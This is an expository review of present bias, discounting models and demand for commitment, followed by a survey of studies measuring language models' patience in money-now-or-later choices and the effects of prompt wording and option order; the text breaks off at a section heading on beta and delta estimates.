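# Present bias and demand for commitment in language models' intertemporal choices

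## What present bias and demand for commitment mean

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending a bonus or saving it. Economists and psychologists often study it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon (the smaller-sooner option) and a larger sum after a delay (the larger-later option). Many people show present bias, which means they give extra weight to whatever happens now. They plan to be patient next year, but when next year comes, they take the early reward. Some people foresee this and look for ways to restrict their own later choices, for instance by putting savings where they cannot easily reach them. Economists call this a demand for commitment.

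Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some models' answers resemble human impatience, but it is unclear why. The models may be reproducing patterns in the human writing they learned from, calculating sensibly with some noise in their answers, or experiencing something like a conflict between motives. Researchers have tested models for present bias many times, with conflicting results, but have hardly tested whether a model would give up options to guard against its own later choices. Results on present bias don't settle that question, because present bias and demand for commitment can each occur without the other, as some simple arithmetic will show.

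### Three ways to discount the future

A discount rate measures how fast the value of a reward falls as its delay grows. In people, the money task tends to yield high rates. *Intertemporal Choice*, a review by Ericson and Laibson (2018), cites an early study by Richard Thaler in which the median annual rate was 20 to 30 percent for delays of three to five years. For delays of one month, it was 40 to 345 percent, depending on the size of the sums. The subjects were therefore more impatient per month over short waits than over long ones.

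The standard economic model has no room for that second fact. Under exponential discounting, a reward x at a delay of t periods has the value

V = δᵗ · x

where the discount factor delta (δ) lies between 0 and 1. Each added period takes away the same proportion. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that when the weight on a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, only this form guarantees that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep to it. The intuition is that 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so nothing about the plan looks different when the time comes.

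Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists first fitted to the behaviour of animals, has a steep early fall and a long flat tail:

V = x / (1 + k·d)

Here d is the delay and k sets how steep the curve is. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with k equal to 1 and delays in days. An agent (economists' word for any decision-maker) compares $100 now with $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's sum is worth 110/2, or 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both sums are delayed by another 30 days, their values are 100/31 and 110/32, or about 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. The preference reverses because the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first reduces it by about 3 percent.

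Hyperbolas are awkward to do algebra with. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, therefore used a simpler substitute that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. It is known as quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. If u₀ is the utility (satisfaction) an agent gets now, u₁ what it gets one period later, and so on, the total is

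U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on. Beta (β) sets the size of a single drop between now and everything later, after which the weights decline exponentially. The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β equals 1. From here on, "present bias" means that an agent's β is below 1.

### $100 or $120

*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) gives 0.7 as a typical estimate of β in people. Suppose an agent has that β, does no other discounting (δ = 1), and gets one unit of utility from each dollar. If it can have $100 today or $120 in a month, it values the $100 at 100 and the $120 at 0.7 × 120 = 84, so it takes the $100.

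If both payments are delayed by a year, neither is immediate, so β shrinks both, to 70 and 84, and the agent prefers the $120. Once the year has passed, with nothing else changed, the comparison is again 100 against 84, and the agent prefers the $100. This switch from the larger-later reward to the smaller-sooner one as the earlier payment becomes immediate is called a preference reversal.

An agent can also take the $100 today because it is impatient, without being present-biased. An exponential agent with δ equal to 0.8 a month does so because it values $120 in a month at 120 × 0.8, or 96. If both payments are moved a year later, it values the $100 at about 6.9 and the $120 at about 6.6, so it still prefers the $100. This agent is extremely impatient but consistent. One choice of $100 today therefore cannot show present bias, and an experimenter has to ask at least about the distant pair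 too.

When an agent answers the near and far questions in one sitting, its answers show how it ranks both pairs today. That it will change its mind as the far pair draws near is still a prediction. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) tested that prediction on economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between a payment and a slightly different one due a week after it, first with the earlier payment due immediately and then with it due four or five weeks ahead. After those weeks had passed, they made the second choice again, with the earlier payment now due immediately. More than half kept their original ranking, though a quarter of these had answered the near and far questions differently in the first sitting. Of the students who changed their minds, about half had originally answered both questions the same way.

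Halevy explains the mismatch by separating three properties. Stationarity means that shifting both payment dates by the same amount doesn't change today's ranking. Time invariance means that the answer to a question such as "now or in a week?" doesn't depend on when it is asked. Time consistency means that the ranking of two payments with fixed dates doesn't change as those dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. Researchers who see present bias in one sitting and infer that a person will later break a plan are therefore usually assuming time invariance, which fails for students whose need for cash goes up and down.

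The example also simplifies by treating money as if it were pleasure. The formulas concern when an agent enjoys something, and a person who receives a dollar today may spend it later. Ericson and Laibson quote Frank Ramsey's 1928 point that a person who can borrow and lend at some interest rate should trade money now against money later at exactly that rate, however impatient that person is for pleasure. Experimenters often use money because it is easy to measure, but choices about money test present bias only indirectly.

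### An offer to lock in the $120

Suppose that, a year ahead, someone offers the agent a contract that deletes the $100 option and leaves only the $120. This contract is a commitment device, an arrangement by which an agent removes one of its own later options or makes it harder or more expensive to choose. How much the agent will pay for the contract depends on how it expects to behave later. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare two extremes: a naive agent believes that its future self will share its present ranking, while a sophisticated agent knows its future self's preferences exactly.

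The naive agent expects to pick the $120 even without the contract. The $120 is worth 84 to it today either way, so it offers nothing for the contract. A year later, the $100 is available immediately and the $120 is still worth only 84 to it, so it takes the $100.

The sophisticated agent foresees this. Without the contract it will end up with $100 in a year, which is worth 70 today. With the contract it will get the $120, which is worth 84 today. It would therefore pay up to $14 for the contract today, or up to $20 at the end of the year. But if the contract is first offered on the day the $100 is payable, signing means exchanging 100 for 84, and even a perfectly sophisticated agent will refuse.

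Most people probably fall between these extremes, knowing they are biased but underestimating by how much. Economists write β̂ for the value of β that an agent expects its future self to have. In this example, the agent foresees its lapse only if β̂ is below about 0.83 (100/120). A small underestimate of the bias can therefore remove all demand for commitment. Laibson illustrates partial naivety with a β̂ of 0.85. An agent with that forecast expects to value the $120 at $102, so it expects to hold out and pays nothing for commitment, even though it knows it is biased.

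Evans and colleagues built both kinds of agent as small hand-written programs, not language models, that walk around a grid looking for a place to eat. The naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The programs differ in how they simulate their own future decisions. The naive walker discounts rewards by their delay from the present, while the sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero at each future step, as its later self will. The detour serves the same purpose as a commitment contract, though it makes the walk longer.

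Foresight can also backfire when no commitment device is available. Suppose an agent can take a treat once, and it is worth 100 today, 110 tomorrow or 150 the day after, with β still at 0.7. A patient agent waits for the 150. A naive agent plans to do the same, since 0.7 × 150 is 105, but tomorrow it takes the 110 because the 150 is still worth only 105 to it. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 110 tomorrow, values that outcome at 77 today, and so takes the 100 now. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, in general, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. An agent that takes a treat at once may therefore be predicting its own choices well, and an experimenter has to offer a commitment device to distinguish this from simple impatience. In this example, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 5 to lock in the 150.

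### Temptation without a reversal

In the beta-delta model, an agent demands commitment because it foresees that its ranking of the options will change. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) derives the same demand for an agent whose preferences never change. In its example, a person in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but knows that the hamburger will be hard to resist at noon. Going to a vegetarian restaurant benefits this person even if they would have ordered the vegetarian dish anyway, because it spares them the struggle of resisting the hamburger.

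To express this they let the agent rank menus, meaning sets of options from which it will choose later. An ordinary decision-maker judges a menu by the best thing on it, so an extra option can never do harm. In their model it can. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The function u gives the ranking the agent would follow if it could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is at the moment of choice. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Its cost of self-control is the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu minus that of the option it chose.

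Suppose the $120 has a u of 120 and a v of 0, and the $100 has a u of 100 and a v of 10. With both on the menu, the sums are 120 and 110, so the agent takes the $120. Resisting the $100 lowers the menu's value by 10, to 110. A menu with only the $120 is worth 120, since there is nothing to resist. The agent would therefore give up as much as 10 to have the $100 removed, even though it would not have taken it. In the theory of menu choice, a temptation is an option that makes a menu worse even if the agent never picks it.

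If the temptation of the $100 rises from 10 to 30, the agent gives in, since 130 is more than 120. The full menu is then worth 130 − 30, or 100, the same as a menu with only the $100 on it, and the agent would pay 20 to have the $100 removed. Its choices now look like those of a sophisticated agent with present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, argue that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate, and also allows the agent to resist temptation. Choices of this kind therefore cannot show which account is right.

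The case with the weaker temptation separates the two. Ericson and Laibson point out that an agent with present bias pays for a commitment only if it changes what the agent will do. Paying to remove an option that one would have turned down is evidence of temptation in the menu sense. A laboratory study by Séverine Toussaert, which Dean (2022) describes to students in *Temptation and Self Control*, tested for this. Subjects did a dull attention task for money and could give up one paid question to read an incredible story from someone's life. Of 120 subjects, 36 percent ranked "no story" above "free to choose" and that above "story for certain", the ranking the theory predicts for a person who is tempted and resists. The share fell to 23 percent when the analysis also took into account what they would pay. Of the 43 people in the larger group, only one guessed that someone with the same ranking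 would give in and read the story.

### What a choice can and cannot show

The table shows what five agents do with the $100 and the $120. The last column gives the most each would pay to have the $100 taken away in advance.

| Agent | $100 now or $120 in a month | Same pair, a year off | Pays for the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 1 | $120 | $120 | 0 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 a month | $100 | $100 | 0 |
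| Present bias, naive | $100 | $120 | 0 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | $100 | $120 | 14 |
| Tempted but resisting | $120 | $120 | 10 |

Economists have often read demand for commitment as a sign of sophisticated present bias, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. This inference is not reliable, because the agent in the last row looks perfectly patient in every money question and still pays for commitment. Nor does present-biased behavior reliably imply demand for commitment. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused" for any agent that chooses more impatiently for now than for later, and some of these agents have no self-control problem. An agent that fears the later payment may never arrive, or has only a vague idea of what it will be worth, can give the same first two answers as a present-biased agent but will see no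 reason to restrict its later choices.

People with real self-control problems may also refuse to commit, because a binding promise reduces their flexibility. Laibson considers a sophisticated agent with a β of 0.7 who must do a task once. The effort costs $20 on average but varies widely from day to day, and each day of delay costs $5. The agent turns down a binding deadline even when it is almost free, preferring to wait for an easy day despite knowing that it will delay too long. People often decline commitment in practice. In the experiments that Dean lists, an average of 45 percent accepted offers to remove options. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, a 2026 field experiment, reports that a survey measure of present bias did not predict which borrowers chose a more structured payment plan, although that kind of measure is crude.

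An agent may also restrict its options for reasons unrelated to self-control. A retirement account that penalises early withdrawals usually offers a tax break too. A general may burn the bridge behind the army to show the enemy that the troops cannot retreat. A choice counts as demand for commitment in the strict sense only if the restriction has no such side benefit and the agent wants it as protection against its own later choice.

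### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers set its billions of internal numbers by training it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing includes diet diaries, personal finance columns and a great deal of behavioural economics, so it may well include the choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, along with the answer people tend to give and the answer textbooks recommend.

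In a later stage, developers train the model to act as a helpful assistant by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Because people ask the assistant for advice, this training is likely to favor prudent answers about money. A patient answer may reflect this later training, and an impatient one the first stage, even if the model doesn't want money at all.

Software draws each piece of a model's text at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A model with no present bias can therefore appear to reverse its preferences. Suppose it picks the $100 half the time, whether the payment is due today or in a year. If each question is asked once, there is a one in four chance of a textbook preference reversal and an equal chance of the opposite one. Only repeated draws can show whether the model picks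 the $100 at different rates in the two cases.

Finally, a model ordinarily carries no memory from one session to the next unless a user or a piece of software supplies it, and its internal numbers stay fixed while people use it. The same prompt, given to the same model under the same settings, will therefore produce the same answer probabilities in January and in June. This means time invariance, which Halevy's students often lacked, holds almost automatically, so a model with real present bias in one session will also be inconsistent across sessions. But the later session has no earlier plan to break unless the experimenter includes the earlier answer in the prompt. Similarly, if the model gives up an option in one session, that option will still be available in the next unless the experimenter removes it.

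## How patient models are when asked about money now or later

Researchers usually measure a language model's patience by asking it many times to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They vary the sums and delays to find the point at which it starts choosing to wait. Studies of this kind date back to 2023. The early ones found models far less patient than people, while some recent ones found them more patient than people. Newer models behave differently, but much of the contrast comes from how each team asked the question and which people it chose for comparison.

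### The first experiments

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens, and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". The smaller reward was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The larger one came one month to three years later, at a return of 5 to 200 percent a year. One question, for example, offered 1,000 tokens in one month or 2,000 tokens in 13 months. Because the models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, the researchers wrote the model's first reply themselves, agreeing to take part. They asked the questions in 22 languages, putting each one 100 times to GPT-3.5 and ten times to GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much.

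GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 percent of the time, and that share hardly changed as the return for waiting rose from 5 to 200 percent. It did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time. It behaved as if it compared dates first and considered amounts only when the dates were equal. A discount rate can't describe this pattern, because the rate is the return at which a chooser starts to wait, and GPT-3.5 had no such threshold.

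GPT-4 did wait more often when waiting paid more. To get a rate from its answers, Goli and Singh assumed that the probability of taking the sooner reward was

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

where S and L are the discounted values of the sooner and later rewards and μ measures noise. With μ near zero the model always takes the option it values more, and with a very large μ it tosses a coin. Estimating μ along with the discount rate keeps randomness from passing for impatience. The resulting rates ran from about 170 to 220 percent a year, which makes a token in a year worth about a third of a token now. The human studies they used for comparison all gave rates below 100 percent. GPT-4's rate fell to 119 percent when they asked in English about dollars. Since no question offered a return above 200 percent, the highest estimates lie at the edge of what the experiment could measure.

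GPT-4's patience also varied with the language of the question. German speakers can use the present tense for something happening tomorrow, while English speakers generally need "will" or "going to". Some research links languages like German with more saving and planning among their speakers. Goli and Singh pooled their ten languages of this type and got a 95 percent confidence interval of 172 to 195 percent a year, against 195 to 221 percent for the 12 languages that mark the future more strictly. When GPT-4 explained its choices, the two intervals overlapped. The difference between the groups is also small compared with the differences between individual languages. GPT-4 took the later reward 29 percent of the time in Malay and 4.9 percent in Russian. Languages also differ in many ways besides tense, including the text a model learns from, so the result is weak evidence that grammar is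 the cause.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a more favorable picture of GPT-3.5. In each of 25 rounds with different exchange rates, the model divided 100 points between a reward today and a reward in a month, and it repeated the whole set 100 times. The study mainly tested whether these choices were consistent. A consistent chooser who picks one combination of rewards when 100 points could also have bought a second should not pick the second in a round where the first would have taken fewer points. GPT-3.5 scored higher on this test than the 347 Americans in a parallel experiment.

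A consistent chooser isn't necessarily patient, though, since one who put every point into today's reward in all 25 rounds would get a perfect consistency score. GPT-3.5's consistency also dropped sharply when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or made it pick from 11 ready-made splits. Goli and Singh offered ready-made options too, so the format may partly explain why GPT-3.5 ignored the returns in their experiment.

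Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models. Each question offered a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now, such as $920. They asked 217 versions of the question, 100 times each, to find the immediate sum at which a model switched between waiting and taking the money now. Before estimating anything, they excluded any model that valued money more after a longer wait or preferred nothing now to some money later. This ruled out six of the nine, including GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and all three versions of Llama 2.

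The three that passed were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. All three discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment on which Ross and colleagues based their own. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4's answers very closely (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit) but Gemini's poorly (0.57), so a single discount parameter does not describe Gemini's choices well. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorised the original studies, although they had reworded the prompts to make this less likely.

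### Lower rates from newer models

The largest recent measurement comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic tests for language models. It asked 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to give their reasons. The larger sum rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay. Each model answered every question 20 times, making 4,800 choices in total.

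For each model, the researchers plotted how often it chose to wait against the sum on offer. A perfectly consistent model would switch from never waiting to always waiting in a single step. They found the step closest to each model's curve, took the corresponding interest rate as the model's discount rate, and used the remaining distance between step and curve to score its reliability. Random choices would score 0.5 and perfectly consistent ones 1. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80.

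The models' discount rates ranged from 3.8 percent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were below 8 percent. In a separate test, researchers told the models what interest rate the user wanted. Every model tested chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time, even when the two options were worth nearly the same at that rate. These models can therefore apply almost any reasonable rate on request. When no rate is given, most use one near the ordinary return on savings and investments. A person who can borrow and lend has reason to value delayed money in much the same way, so these rates seem to reflect calculation more than impatience.

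*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists give to people. It has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. Under the hyperbolic formula V = x/(1 + kd), a person with a k of about 0.25 a day is indifferent between these two sums, so taking the $31 suggests a higher k. The score is the k that fits the most answers.

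Two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, scored 0.0025 and 0.0016 respectively. Claude and Gemini also scored 0.0016. Human controls in the study used for comparison scored about 0.013, five to eight times as high as the models' scores.

But a closer test of the two Qwen models cast doubt on their low scores. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, both above the human figure from the ordinary questionnaire. Qwen3-8B had one on only eight. Near a switching point, a difference of one dollar could reverse the answer, but the switching points were far from where a single k would put them. The questionnaire assigns a k to any set of answers, even those of a model with no stable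 discount rate.

### One scale for all of them

A rate of 119 percent a year and a k of 0.0016 a day are easier to compare as the amount each chooser would need later to give up $100 today. For a yearly rate r, that amount after t years is 100 × (1 + r)ᵗ, or 100 × eʳᵗ if interest compounds continuously, as in EconEvals. For a Kirby score k, it is 100 × (1 + kd), where d is the number of days. With a k of 0.0016, the amount after 30 days is 100 × 1.048, or about $105.

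| Chooser | Measured rate | Needed in a month | Needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Fish and colleagues) | 5.4% for a month, 4.7% for a year | $100.45 | $105 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Fish and colleagues) | 24.8% for a month, 12.0% for a year | $102 | $113 |
| Danish people (cited by Goli and Singh) | 28% a year | $102 | $128 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0016 a day | $105 | $158 |
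| Qwen3-4B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0025 a day | $108 | $191 |
| GPT-4, dollars in English (Goli and Singh) | 119% a year | $107 | $219 |
| Human controls (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.013 a day | $139 | $575 |

The one-year figures for the Kirby scores are less reliable than the one-month figures, because the questionnaire's delays end at about six months. At one month, the figures for GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen3-4B in 2026 differ by less than a dollar. One paper presents its model as less patient than people and the other as more patient, mainly because the two papers' human groups differ so much in patience. GPT-4 and the models that took the Kirby questionnaire fall between the two groups.

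The EconEvals rates are lower than almost all the others in the table, and the choice of human benchmark cannot explain the difference. GPT-5, for example, would wait a month for an extra 45 cents.

### Why the rates differ

Newer models explain part of the fall in rates since 2023, but we can't tell how much because none of these studies gave the same model both an old prompt and a new one. In EconEvals, Anthropic's rates fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's rose from 5.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Reliability improved more steadily with release date. Recent models have a clearer switching point, though not always a lower one.

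Even a single model's discount rate can vary with the length of the delay. GPT-4o discounted at 12.7 percent a year over one month and at 5.7 percent over one year. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may be factoring in a fixed cost of waiting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, once turned down $105 in a month and explained that $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track of a future payment. A fixed cost of $1 on $100 adds about 12 percentage points to a yearly rate measured over one month, but 0.2 points to one measured over five years. Comparing yearly rates from studies with different delays is therefore risky.

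The size of the sums may matter too, since people usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The Kirby questionnaire uses tens of dollars, and EconEvals uses $100. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a test of models that reason before they answer, varies the later reward between $25, $55 and $85.

A model's patience can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"). In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4 chose the later reward 34.5 percent of the time when it did this, up from 16 percent when it didn't, and its discount rate fell to between about 120 and 150 percent. It wrote more about risk and uncertainty when the delay was longer.

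With Qwen3-4B, written reasoning had the opposite effect. It switched on only ten Kirby questions, down from 26. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, saying that the $31 gave it "immediate access to the money". When the later amount was $85, it had also mentioned inflation, which is close to nothing over seven days. Mean k covers only questions with a switching point, which leaves out the most extreme refusals, so its fall from 0.076 to 0.043 is not a sign of patience. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of questions with a switching point from eight to 12.

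Written reasoning therefore doesn't always make models patient. GPT-4 seems to have weighed liquidity, inflation and opportunity cost against the sum on offer, while Qwen3-4B repeated these stock phrases of financial advice whatever the sum. EconEvals required every model to explain its answers, which may have lowered some of the reported rates.

### Choosing for someone else

Goli and Singh told the model to act as a survey participant, and Ross and colleagues told it that the options were its own. Fish and colleagues told it to choose for a user. Whose money it is could matter a good deal, since developers train models to give people careful advice. Ross and colleagues saw signs of this in a gambling task, where GPT-4's attitude to losses changed in one way when it played a teenager or a pensioner and in another when it advised one. None of these studies tested the effect on patience directly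 by keeping the sums and delays fixed and changing only whose money it was.

The choices models make for users are also the ones with practical consequences. In *Heuristics, Biases, and Preferences of AI*, a dissertation on the time and risk preferences of generative systems, Suh (2025) argues that businesses and regulators need measurements of these preferences as AI begins to shape finance and health care.

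Models may assume a lot about a user from their country alone. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether to accept between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to a user's appointment, varying only the user's country across 193 countries. All five required the most money for users in Europe. The average was $12.20 for a user in Europe and $7.50 for one in Africa. For two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation. Its people's patience, as measured in earlier surveys, accounted for less than 30 percent in every model.

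These prices are not discount rates, because a delayed appointment takes up an hour of someone's time, while a person waiting for a delayed payment can spend the month on other things. But the results suggest that a model choosing for a user may be estimating that user's circumstances. If so, a patience score from EconEvals may reflect the model's assumptions about a typical user more than any preference of its own.

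### Order and wording

Fish and colleagues tested small changes of wording by giving the user 36 different names. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in rates, and the name explained 0.3 percent. Changing the name barely alters the prompt, though. When He and colleagues tried three wordings of their whole question, Mistral-Large-3's continental averages ranged from $9 to $18 under the first two. Under the third, it gave $25, the highest price possible, for all 193 countries.

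The order of the options can affect a model's choice just as much. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years, with 960 prompts per model. When they set no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time when that option was listed second and 17 percent when it was listed first. Its overall rate of 55 percent is therefore not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to wait in either order.

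Most of the prompts added a deadline for the money to arrive. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right choice however patient the chooser is. The strongest commercial models chose it 95 to 100 percent of the time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose it only about half the time, because it almost always took whichever option was listed first.

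Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models passed by using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early money", because their answers change at exactly ten years. That change alone is weak evidence, since the right answer also changes at ten years. Better evidence is that at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time, the smaller Claude models began to choose based on the order of the options, though Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

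The same experiment gives a rough check on the EconEvals rates. Anyone with a discount rate below about 18 percent a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. EconEvals estimates GPT-5's rate at 4.9 percent, so it should always wait. Its successor, GPT-5.4, chose the $100,000 only 62.5 percent of the time, although it always waited when the later amount was $300,000. The difference between the models or concern about risk over ten years may explain some of this gap, but a rate estimated from one prompt may also not predict choices under another.

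Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, help explain why order has such uneven effects. They studied choices between investments with different risks, not different dates, but the mechanism should be the same. Before choosing an answer, a model computes an internal score, u, for each possible one. The odds of answering A instead of B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

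where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls randomness. Across 12 models, Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change the gap between the scores. The models' ranking of the options stayed fairly stable.

Suppose that τ is 1 and moving A to the top of the list adds 1 to its score. If A was already ahead by 3, its probability rises from about 95 to 98 percent. If the two options were level, it rises from 50 to 73 percent. A discount rate is estimated from the point where the options are level, so it relies on the answers that order can change most. Asking in both orders, as Goli and Singh and Fish and colleagues did, balances the effect out on average, but a model that follows the order of the options still doesn't have a preference about time.

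### Impatience without present bias

If a model chooses $100 today unless it is offered at least $110 in a month, it may be present-biased, applying a β of 0.91 to everything that isn't immediate. A model without present bias would give the same answer if it discounted every month by 9 percent, allowed for a 9 percent chance that the later payment never arrives, or treated the bother of waiting as equivalent to losing $10.

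Goli and Singh ruled out present bias by always setting the sooner reward a month away, so that β would drop out of the comparison. GPT-4's rate of around 200 percent therefore reflects very steep discounting without present bias. Ross and colleagues, Fish and colleagues and the Kirby questionnaire all offered the smaller sum immediately, so their rates may combine present bias with other influences.

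A low discount rate is more informative than a high one because it limits how large present bias can be. GPT-5 would give up $100 now for as little as about $100.45 in a month. Even if present bias explained the whole 45 cents, GPT-5's β would be at least 0.995. A person with the typical β of 0.7 would need about $143. So on this task, any present bias GPT-5 has is much smaller than a typical person's. These choices were about money for a user, though, and a model that treats money as something to invest could answer differently about an immediate pleasure.

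If a model does prefer the early money, the test is to move both payments into the future, as with the $100 and the $120. *Sparks of Rationality* includes such pairs, for example $20 today or $25 in 14 days, and then $20 in 28 days or $25 in 42 days.

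## Whether models' preferences reverse as rewards draw near

Researchers can look for preference reversals in three ways. The first is to ask only about choices between a reward today and a larger one later, such as $1,000 now or more after a month, a year or five years, and to fit a discount curve to the answers. If value falls steeply at first and slowly later, the curve predicts a reversal, but the researcher has not observed one. The second is to offer the same pair of rewards twice, once with the earlier reward available immediately and once with an equal delay added to both. Both answers still reflect how the chooser ranks the options today. The third is to record a choice about distant rewards, let time pass, and ask again when the earlier reward is available. Only this test, which Halevy gave to his students, can show an agent abandoning its own plan.

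Of six studies of language models, three fitted discount curves to the models' choices, two added the same delay to both rewards, and one used questions with and without such a delay but analysed them together. None repeated its questions after time had passed. The studies' results differ on the shape of the discount curve and how often models' preferences reverse.

### Hyperbolas and exponentials

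Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers switched the order of the options between tries. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model chose as often as the $1,000. If that sum was $1,250, a dollar at that delay was worth 80 cents now to the model. They fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to these values and measured the average error of each.

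The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's values closely, and the exponential fitted them poorly. The larger the model, the better the hyperbola fitted and the worse the exponential did. The main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve, so this trend doesn't cover them.

How much a chooser cares about the future depends on the height of its discount curve, whichever formula fits best. Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbola's long tail that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show this. A payment of $1,000 in five years is worth $143 today under a hyperbola with a k of 0.1 a month, compared with $740 under an exponential that loses half a percent a month.

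A preprint on wording, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, found the opposite shape. Its models discounted exponentially, although they shared three other habits with people:

- The magnitude effect is greater patience with larger sums. A person may take $10 today over $12 in a month, but wait a month for $12,000 instead of taking $10,000 today.
- The sign effect is steeper discounting of gains than of losses. A person who wants $120 to wait a month for $100 may refuse to pay even $105 next month to put off a $100 bill.
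- The hidden-zero effect comes from spelling out what each option leaves unsaid. People become more patient when "$100 today or $120 in a month" becomes "$100 today and $0 in a month, or $0 today and $120 in a month".

The models did not show a fourth human tendency, the decimal effect, in which people discount round sums, such as $25.00, more steeply than sums with odd cents, such as $25.12.

The preprint treats the exponential curve and the absence of the decimal effect as signs that models are not simply repeating published findings. The curve is the better evidence, because textbooks on the subject cover hyperbolic discounting and a model that copied the literature should reproduce it. A model might fail to show the decimal effect only because few people have written about it. The preprint attributes the effect of wording on choices to associations between words.

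A discount formula based only on sums and dates cannot explain the hidden-zero effect, because writing out the zeros changes the answers without changing the sums or the dates. By contrast, such a formula can accommodate the magnitude and sign effects if its rate depends on the size of the sum and on whether it is a gain or a loss.

The two findings about the shape of discounting may conflict less than they seem. Exponential and hyperbolic curves are almost the same for a patient chooser. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $100 in five years is worth about $78 on the exponential curve and $80 on the hyperbolic one. At 5 percent a month, it is worth about $5 on the exponential curve and $25 on the hyperbolic one. The curves separate clearly only when discounting is steep or delays are very long, so two careful studies could find different shapes because they used different models, sums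 and delays.

In EconEvals, GPT-4o discounted more steeply over short delays than over long ones. This is consistent with hyperbolic discounting, but a fixed cost of waiting, which Fish and colleagues suggested, would produce the same pattern.

### Estimates of beta and delta

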